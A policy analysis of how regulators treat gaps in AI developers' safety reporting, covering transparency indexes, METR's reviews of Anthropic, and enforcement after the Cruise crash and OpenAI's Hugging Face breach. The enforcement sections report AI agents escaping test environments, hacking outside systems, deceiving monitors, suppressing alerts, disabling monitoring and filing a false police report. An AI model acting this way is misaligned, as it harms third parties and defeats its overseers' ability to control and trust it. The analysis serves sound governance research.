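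The power to halt a model would also give officials leverage over a company in unrelated disputes. Early in 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop certain limits on military use of its models. Anthropic sued and called the decision retaliation. Under the Risk Evaluation Act, an official with a grudge could keep asking for more "necessary" material. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act makes abuse harder by requiring written reasons, disclosure of the evidence and notice to Congress within three days. But the Secretary must publish final orders and doesn't have to publish provisional ones, and 45 days without ordinary court review is long enough to spoil a launch. An official might get what they wanted from a company just by threatening an order.

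## Audits of what AI developers have reported

Researchers have checked AI developers' published documents against long lists of what they should contain, and no company's record was complete. Regulators would have to act against the whole industry if every gap triggered a sanction or pause. But if they acted only on the most basic gap, the lack of any safety framework, they would miss the developers of the most capable models, who publish more than their rivals.

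### Transparency indexes and safety grades

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* is the broadest of these audits. It is the third edition of a yearly survey of companies that build foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most AI products. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, covering subjects from training data to economic impact. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

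The fall in transparency scores may overstate how much more secretive companies became in a year. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* acknowledges that the researchers updated their indicators for the first time in 2025, and they also added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Adding companies doesn't explain why Meta fell from 60 to 31, though stricter indicators might explain part of it. Scores clustered around 75, 35 and 15, according to Stanford University (2025). IBM scored highest, although its models are far from the most capable.

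Much of the index has little to do with dangerous capabilities. A regulator worried about biological weapons wouldn't halt a model because its developer was vague about who labelled the training data. But the companies were also very secretive about how much computing they used for training, which determines whether the laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to a model.

According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports for the transparency index, and the research team prepared the other six, including Anthropic's. Companies that take part can point to evidence an outsider would miss, so participation may explain some of the difference in scores.

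The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on safety. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, and gave it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, on a scale where an A is 4.0), ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01). Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got grades in the D range, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

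The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the experts agreed. The index gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. A C+ corresponds to 2.3, and OpenAI's average is 0.02 below that. If a law fined every company graded below C+, whether OpenAI was fined would depend on that 0.02 difference.

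The written findings are more useful to a regulator than the grades. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. These trials measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help, so they are the most direct test of whether a model helps anyone build a weapon. Almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Meta had left out tests for manipulation, and xAI had no data on whether its model could do AI research.

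The experts also disagreed about how to judge companies that disclosed little. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had published almost nothing about how they treat whistleblowers. Some experts found too little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. On dangerous capabilities, companies that offered little to assess mostly got an F, which amounts to an adverse inference. Four companies didn't answer the institute's 35-question survey, and answering it is one of the indicators.

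In July 2025, the French nonprofit SaferAI scored companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0 per cent for a practice the framework didn't mention to 100 per cent for an exemplary one. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that SaferAI's chief executive thought many were still far from adequate. Google DeepMind, which Meta had overtaken since the previous round, objected that the scores left out some of its safety work. An outside auditor can't easily refute that objection, because a company may do more than it writes down.

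None of these projects tests whether a company has obeyed the law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that company practices fell short of the EU's code of practice, particularly on independent oversight and measurable thresholds. The 2026 edition lists relevant provisions of the code and the three state laws beside its indicators, but only as background for the experts. A low grade is therefore a reason to investigate a company but doesn't by itself prove a violation.

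### OpenAI and the wording of its own framework

A checklist can establish that a company has a safety framework, but it is harder to judge whether the company has followed it, as OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 showed. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first that OpenAI treated as High risk for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets safeguards for each level of risk.

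The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the High level also required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) and that OpenAI had released the model without them. The group therefore accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, which holds large developers to their own frameworks, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

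OpenAI had raised the problem itself in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. It wrote that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring the safeguards for any internal use of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI had meant to require them only when that capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had no evidence that this model was autonomous enough.

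Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity in the text. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from well before the dispute, describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers these safeguards. That supports the critics only slightly, because autonomy could still be a second condition even if cybersecurity is the only such category.

OpenAI reported that it had no robust test of autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of computing tasks. In the same document, it wrote that the model's hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers also saw the model make progress on hard problems over tens of hours. However, the model solved none of the challenges in one outside firm's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

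The company also handled uncertainty about hacking and autonomy in opposite ways. It treated the model as High risk for hacking because it couldn't rule that level out, but it treated the lack of evidence about autonomy as a reason not to require the extra safeguards. It monitored its staff's use of the model after the fact, but conceded that this wouldn't prevent harm well enough to meet its own standard for internal deployment. A framework could avoid this kind of dispute by stating what happens when a test is inconclusive.

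OpenAI allegedly failed to do what it had promised in its framework. But it had named the safeguard and the missing test in the system card and explained its reasoning, so an auditor using a checklist might have found the card complete.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The argument continued in July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026). Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the models behind the breach clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

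By then, the critics had a larger complaint, about OpenAI's promise to halt development of any model that reached its top level, Critical, until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought the models had reached that level on a plain reading of the definition. But the definition requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston accepted that the flaws used at Hugging Face might not meet it. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions on the point, though it promised a technical report. In August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and started preparing a new version of the framework to replace the one containing the disputed clause.

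Even a numerical threshold can lead to disputes. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account for the Midas Project, reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model built for coding.

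Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary commitment. This avoided the risk of breaking a detailed promise. Gallagher found that the compliance framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding measures to them, so Anthropic would probably pass an audit against it.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its voluntary commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the commitment had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't believe this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments. This is one insider's account, but it fits the economic models of the incentive not to test. A pause triggered by a missing report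 would put less pressure on developers to understate capabilities, because they could avoid the pause by reporting what they found.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An auditor who can read confidential material can judge whether a report's evidence supports its conclusion, as METR has done for several of Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and Anthropic gave it the unredacted text. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, METR found the evidence "generally clearly represented" but wanted more analysis in places. In May METR (2026) reviewed the original and updated versions of a section on the risks of automating AI research. Both times it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to resemble the newer text, and promised another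 review if the published changes affected its opinion. This arrangement works much like a cure period, but no penalty follows it.

METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was more critical. Anthropic had argued in its August risk report that, as of July, the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it attributed the low risk mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* also describes METR as questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low.

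Anthropic had been fairly candid. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several embarrassing things the company disclosed, including agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources and repeated training on examples of models faking good behaviour. But a developer can report a lot of bad news and still lack evidence for its main claim.

A rule that halted models whenever the evidence was inadequate would have halted Anthropic's, even though its reviewer thought the risk was probably low. Anthropic could have kept running them under a rule that required a finding of danger. If the models are safe mainly because they can't yet do enough damage, that reason for thinking them safe weakens as they improve. METR's reasoning therefore supports a different response, in which an authority could let the current models run but require better evidence before the developer builds or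 deploys a much stronger one.

Some of the information Anthropic withheld from the public also reflected badly on the company. Unpublished examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who graded the published report would have been too generous. Redactions don't always matter this much. METR stated that, with the exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But in a later investigation of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, some of the findings that most informed METR's view of the risk were redacted, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers of the public text can't tell whether the redactions matter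 to the conclusions unless the reviewer explains. A regulator could require such a statement with every redacted report, which would add very little work.

### What to disclose about internal models

Public documents contain the least information about the models that developers use internally. In the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use. It said that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use by staff. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

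Charnock and colleagues propose a list of disclosures for internal models. They count any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems, even if the public can use it too. Other researchers count a model as internal only if outsiders can't use it, which would exempt a publicly available model that also helps to train its successor.

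The list has four parts:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models relate to public ones, how they score on tests of AI research and programming, and what share of the computing for running models they use.
- **Usage:** what the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how the developer monitors the models, and whether it has tried to make them evade that monitoring.
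- **Governance:** which uses the developer forbids, who has access, and what it plans to do if a model behaves in a worrying way.

If developers won't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four items: the behaviour that developers watch for and their planned response, the differences from public models, the safety measures in place, and the share of training changes that experts review. The last is a good choice because a number leaves less room for careful wording, and because an uncaught error or sabotage in a training change could pass into the next model.

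Disclosure has risks. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it. Rivals could speed up if they learn that a company has moved a lot of computing to internal research. Pressure to publish may discourage a developer from looking closely at its own practices. A developer may also cite a competitor's weaker controls as proof that its own are good enough.

Leaving sensitive details out of the public version would address most of these concerns, but Charnock and colleagues admit that it wouldn't remove a developer's fear that the regulator will find its practices inadequate. That fear would be greater if an inadequate answer could lead to a pause.

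They also discuss when a developer should update its report. It would do so every 90 days, or sooner if a change undermined its published safety case, the argument that its use of the model is safe. A large jump in capability would require a full report, but if nothing important had changed, the developer might only need to confirm that. This would rely on the developer to notice changes, and frequent updates could tempt it to rush them.

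A written report is also hard to verify. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because the documents create a record that regulators can use later. That seems optimistic, given that the maximum fine in California is $1 million. Their own example supports giving outside testers access more than it supports requiring written reports. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not have listed these in a report, because it apparently didn't know about them.

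### If every gap were a trigger

The Future of Life Institute's findings allow a rough count of how many developers different triggers would catch.

| Gap used as a trigger | Developers caught, out of nine | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| No human uplift trial on the flagship model | 9 | All |
| No account of how outside testing related to internal use | 8 | All but OpenAI |
| No public whistleblower policy | 7 | All but Anthropic and OpenAI |
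| No published system prompt (a model's standing instructions) or description of intended behaviour | 6 | All but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI |
| No published safety framework | 4 | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai |
| No answer to the institute's survey | 4 | Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI |

*Counts from the 2026 index, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Some of these items aren't legal duties, and some of the companies may fall outside particular laws.*

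A pause triggered by any gap in reporting would stop all nine developers. For biological weapons, the most important gap is the lack of an uplift trial. Nobody has run one, so its absence can't help an official decide which developer to investigate first, and a deadline for all developers would make more sense than a penalty. The missing whistleblower policies and system prompts are worth correcting, but they seem unlikely to change a decision about whether a model is safe to release.

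Sanctioning companies for having no safety framework would miss Anthropic and OpenAI, which made the models that most alarmed governments in 2026. This trigger looks the most reasonable, since the failure is basic and easy to prove, but the four companies it would catch are all outside the top three for safety. Anthropic ranks first and OpenAI second. The experts regarded OpenAI most highly for the breadth of its risk assessment, and its models broke into Hugging Face the month the index came out.

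This weakens the case for reading a gap as a sign of danger. Suppose the proportions in the earlier illustration were reversed, so that only 20 per cent of dangerous models but 60 per cent of harmless ones had gaps in their reports, because the companies with the most capable models also had the most staff to write them. The chance that a model with a gap was dangerous would then be

0.02 × 0.2 / (0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.6) ≈ 0.7%

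In that case, the chance of danger where there is a gap would be lower than the illustration's average of 2 per cent. Nobody has measured the real proportions, and nine companies are too few to estimate them. A weaker model that nobody has tested can also be dangerous, particularly if anyone can download it. But a regulator that relied on gaps alone could easily spend its time on the wrong companies.

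The count also leaves out false reports, the most serious kind of disclosure gap. The Future of Life Institute can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a developer that lied about running a test would get credit for it. Outsiders also can't reliably tell whether a company withheld a test or never ran it. In February 2026 Google released an updated version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, against 31.1 per cent for the model it was supposedly based on. According to Gallagher, Google first told the Midas Project that its existing safety evaluations applied, and later that it had run additional ones. A week after the release, Google published a model card for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the Midas Project suspects the update was already using. If that is right, the report was a week late, but if the existing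 evaluations did apply, Google may not have owed a new report.

An official with the power to demand the test records and their dates could have settled that question in a day or two. Many governments aren't yet set up to do this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), a checklist study of 24 countries, found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. It also found that most were weaker at evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions.

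## Cases in which regulators acted on missing information about AI

In October 2023, California took Cruise's driverless taxis off the road 22 days after a crash, partly because the company had given officials an incomplete account of it. No authority seems to have halted a leading AI model for a similar reason. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California took almost four months to sue, and the European Commission was still sending questions in November. Much of the difference is that California could stop Cruise's cars by suspending its permits, while OpenAI doesn't need a permit to build or test a model.

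### Cruise in California

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a vehicle in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

The next day Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the officials saw a video that ended at the first stop, and Cruise didn't tell them that the car had moved again. They found out from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial driverless service and driverless testing. KQED reported that Cruise said it would stop all its driverless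 operations in the city.

The regulations let the DMV suspend a commercial permit if it decides the cars aren't safe, or if the company has "misrepresented any information" about their safety. The DMV used both grounds. It treated Cruise's silence as a misrepresentation, without alleging that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone. It said the omission had made it harder to judge the cars' safety in time.

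The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension. Cruise had to show that it had corrected the problems to get its commercial permit back. It had five days to request a hearing, which the DMV then had to hold within 21 days, but a request would not have lifted the suspension.

#### How much the omission mattered

Cruise might have lost its permits because of the crash alone. The DMV took the pull-over manoeuvre as a sign that the cars might not respond safely when a person was hurt, and that concern would have applied even if Cruise had described everything on the first day.

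But there are signs that the omission made the response harsher. The California DMV issued a separate order on Cruise's driverless testing permit, based on the company's failure to disclose the manoeuvre. The DMV left in place Cruise's permit to test cars with a safety driver. In August 2023, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV had only asked the company to halve its fleet. The October crash was much worse for the person involved, so comparing the two responses can't isolate the effect of the omission.

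Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the incident and published the findings in January 2024. The lawyers concluded that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. The staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it because they had decided to rely on the video to show it. The lawyers criticised Cruise's leadership and its "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had tried to deceive regulators.

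Cruise paid for the review, so the review's conclusion about intent deserves some caution. If that conclusion is right, though, a rule that punished only deliberate concealment might not have covered the meeting. An AI developer in Cruise's position would probably rely on the good-faith exemption in California's SB 53. The dispute over the video also shows the weakness of reporting in meetings, since officials and the company could disagree about what had appeared on a screen in a way they couldn't about a written report.

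Cruise had also filed written reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, and these left out the dragging. The penalties for incomplete reporting came slowly:

- In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises robotaxi services in the state, fined Cruise $112,500 for withholding information.
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports.
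- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in return for a deferred prosecution.

These sums, about $2.1 million in all, are the best measure of the legal penalty for Cruise's omission alone. The wider losses were far larger. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days of the suspension, its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff in December. General Motors, its owner, had spent more than $10 billion on the business before it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Nobody can say how much of that loss came from the omission, because the crash, the loss of trust and the cost of the business all contributed.

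Cruise lost its permits even though it gave the DMV the full footage when asked. It might have kept them if the DMV had allowed a cure period, which lets a company complete its account before being penalized. Refusing one gave companies a good reason to disclose bad news early, since completing the account later wouldn't protect them. The refusal also gave Cruise less reason to cooperate once officials had found the omission, but the DMV partly made up for this by making the return of the commercial permit depend on what Cruise did next.

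### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The public and state officials learned about it, and about related incidents, in stages:

- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had breached its security.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. By its account, it had learned of the attack from Hugging Face.
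- **Early August:** Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).
- **September:** California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation. On 23 September news organisations reported that OpenAI's models had tried to breach other targets too, including an Australian government website.
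- **30 September:** Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information.
- **16 November:** California sued OpenAI.

The California Attorney General's Office announced that Bonta had served the subpoena on OpenAI "yesterday", and *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* (Grande, 2026) dates that announcement to 1 October, which would put the subpoena on 30 September. Some reports put it in October.

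Early accounts disagreed on basic facts. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model. OpenAI said one of the two models was unreleased and both had been in an internal test. The difference matters because many duties in AI law begin only when a developer releases a model.

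#### Why state law may not have required a report

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that OpenAI was arguably not obliged to tell any state about the breach. Of the three state laws it covers, only California's was in force. Three of that law's four categories of critical safety incident require actual injury, death or very large damage, so only the fourth, for models that deceive their developer, could have applied.

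An incident has to meet three conditions to fall into that category, and Arnold and Llerena found each of them uncertain:

1. **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring.** The models got around their restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available, and in July the public didn't know whether they had tried to hide it.
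2. **This happened outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour.** The incident arguably meets this condition. OpenAI was testing for hacking ability, but apparently had not planned for an attack on a real company.
3. **The incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest to satisfy. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, a long way from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute.

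Later allegations affect the first condition. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI developed models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If he proves this happened in the July incident, the case for a mandatory report would be stronger, but the third condition would still be in doubt.

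Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that a developer has to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has risen before it knows whether the law requires a report, but officials need the report to answer those questions. They want developers to report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose a security failure, even if nobody is hurt. A developer busy containing an incident could send a short notice first and the details later. They also want states to be able to write detailed reporting rules, demand further information and share what they learn with federal officials.

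A duty to report might have added little to what OpenAI published about the Hugging Face breach itself. California's reporting deadline is 15 days after discovery, and OpenAI's announcement came five days after Hugging Face's. The state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. But Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how secure the test environment had been, what instructions the models had received, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether similar incidents had happened before.

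Regulators have acted on missing information about AI in at least one case. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. A broader reporting rule might have warned officials before July, but only if OpenAI had noticed the intrusion at the time.

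#### What California says OpenAI withheld

If state law didn't require a report in July, OpenAI's silence before the announcement wasn't a disclosure gap. The subpoena then created a specific duty to supply information. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents". He alleges that it handed over only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described some security incidents in general terms.

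OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026). Pusateri also said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI company has identified. He said that after the incident, OpenAI published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from its instructions.

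Both sides may be describing the same exchanges accurately, because a company can hold several briefings and still leave out records that an investigator wants. Whether OpenAI's answers were incomplete depends on the wording of the subpoena and what OpenAI had in its files. No court has yet ruled on either.

The complaint cites OpenAI's own statement to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). IBTimes UK points out that these self-reported incidents are not confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control might mean a serious intrusion or something much smaller, so the total is hard to interpret without the details that Bonta wants.

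The figure also shows that answering an investigator can be risky. OpenAI disclosed a count that outsiders didn't have, and Bonta used it in a lawsuit and at a press conference. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that under voluntary reporting, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. Kaplow and Shavell's discount for self-reporting is meant to prevent this. Bonta may reply that OpenAI gave the number only under investigation and withheld the details, in which case it hadn't earned much of a discount.

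#### An old law instead of the new one

Bonta brought the case under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. The complaint's title page doesn't cite SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of SB 53 could in principle support a claim under it. But the main allegations are that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

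Under the older laws, Bonta doesn't have to show that the breach was a critical safety incident or that anyone died. He can also ask the court to order changes to how OpenAI tests its models, while the penalty clause in SB 53 provides only for fines. If a judge barred OpenAI from running certain tests until it had better safeguards, the order would work much like a pause.

The fines under the Unfair Competition Law are small by comparison. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by OpenAI's two named entities, the total would be

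80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A single violation of SB 53 carries a penalty of up to $1 million. Courts can count violations of the older law differently, for example by the number of people a misleading statement reached, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Either could greatly increase the amount OpenAI would have to pay.

The lawsuit may produce the missing information even if the state loses. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence, could generate "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Discovery would be slow, and a settlement before trial might keep much of the evidence private.

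The Federal Trade Commission has opened an investigation of the whole industry, and four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies on 12 November. The nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law and ask for an injunction. Their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), describes incidents at several of these companies, including a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. This partly supports Pusateri's point that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI withheld information about its own incidents.

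#### Florida's request for a halt

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wanted a court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing frontier models unless an outside party oversaw the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. OpenAI could in theory have ended such a pause by accepting an outside overseer, so the request resembles the pauses that some bills would create.

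Florida was already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's Office had accused the company of making minors addicted to the product, relying on the state's consumer protection law and on public nuisance, much as Bonta later did. It is harder for a state to argue that a court should halt frontier research. Courts usually grant a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff will probably win and would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair. Florida would also have to explain why a state court should control research that takes place mostly elsewhere.

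Uthmeier's proposed condition is a lack of oversight, not an incomplete report. OpenAI could have answered every question in full and still had no outside overseer. But an overseer with access to the company's records would be well placed to find gaps in its disclosures, including incidents that OpenAI had missed.

The only pause that took effect in the case was voluntary. OpenAI halted its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August, more than a month before California's subpoena. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that OpenAI also promised more isolated test environments and more resources for stopping misbehaving agents. Officials had already demanded that the company preserve its records, and publicity was intense, so the pause doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without outside pressure.

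### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act.

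The AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". A model provider that took this to mean that answering was optional would be taking a risk, because companies may ignore some requests about AI systems but none about AI models.

Later accounts give different dates because they describe different questions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the requests in mid-October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises that article, the AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and was asking about the Hugging Face breach and about an Anthropic model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing people familiar with the matter, also dates the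 questions about the incidents to October.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the AI Office had first asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models already on the market. On 6 November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. The most likely sequence is therefore general requests on 24 August, some contact about the incidents in October and detailed questions on 6 November.

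The November questions covered how many incidents had occurred, which ones had affected Europe and which models were involved. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, and asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents had been doing. If so, a heavier penalty for failing to report can't produce the missing information. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the Associated Press. To learn of incidents that a developer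 has missed, an authority needs either a rule about how well the developer must monitor its models or access to the underlying records.

#### Whether the Act applies

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and these models were being tested. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument should be easier to make for models already on sale, because the duty to assess systemic risk continues after release. One of the two OpenAI models was GPT-5.6 Sol, but the other was unreleased.

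The Commission may have a simpler case if a company undercounted its incidents when answering the November questions. It could try to fine the company for an incomplete answer without having to prove that the original testing broke the Act. The company might still object that questions about exempt research were unlawful.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg added that the proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

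#### Calls for firmer enforcement

Several groups think the Commission should do more than ask questions. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to use the full range of measures, from evaluating models to fining companies and removing models from the market. The signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare, such as their use of computing power and their test results.

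Checking declarations fits these incidents better than removing models from the market. The Commission lacks a count of past incidents, and that information is in the companies' logs. Evaluating a model could show whether it might break out of a test environment again, but not how often other agents did so in June. Removing a public model also would not stop the developer from running the kind of internal test that caused the incidents, unless the order covered internal use.

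### Speed, legal basis and proof

| | Cruise | California and OpenAI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The car's movement after its first stop | Details of more than 80 losses of control | The number of incidents and their effect in Europe |
| How officials learned of the problem | From another agency | From public disclosures, the press and OpenAI's own answers | From company reports and the press |
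| Legal basis | Permit rules | Unfair competition and public nuisance laws | Power to request information under the AI Act |
| Speed | 22 days from crash to suspension | 71 days from OpenAI's announcement to subpoena, 118 to lawsuit | 108 days from OpenAI's announcement to the November questions |
| What the authority must establish | Its own finding, open to challenge at a hearing | Its claims, in court | Very little for a request; intent or negligence for a fine |
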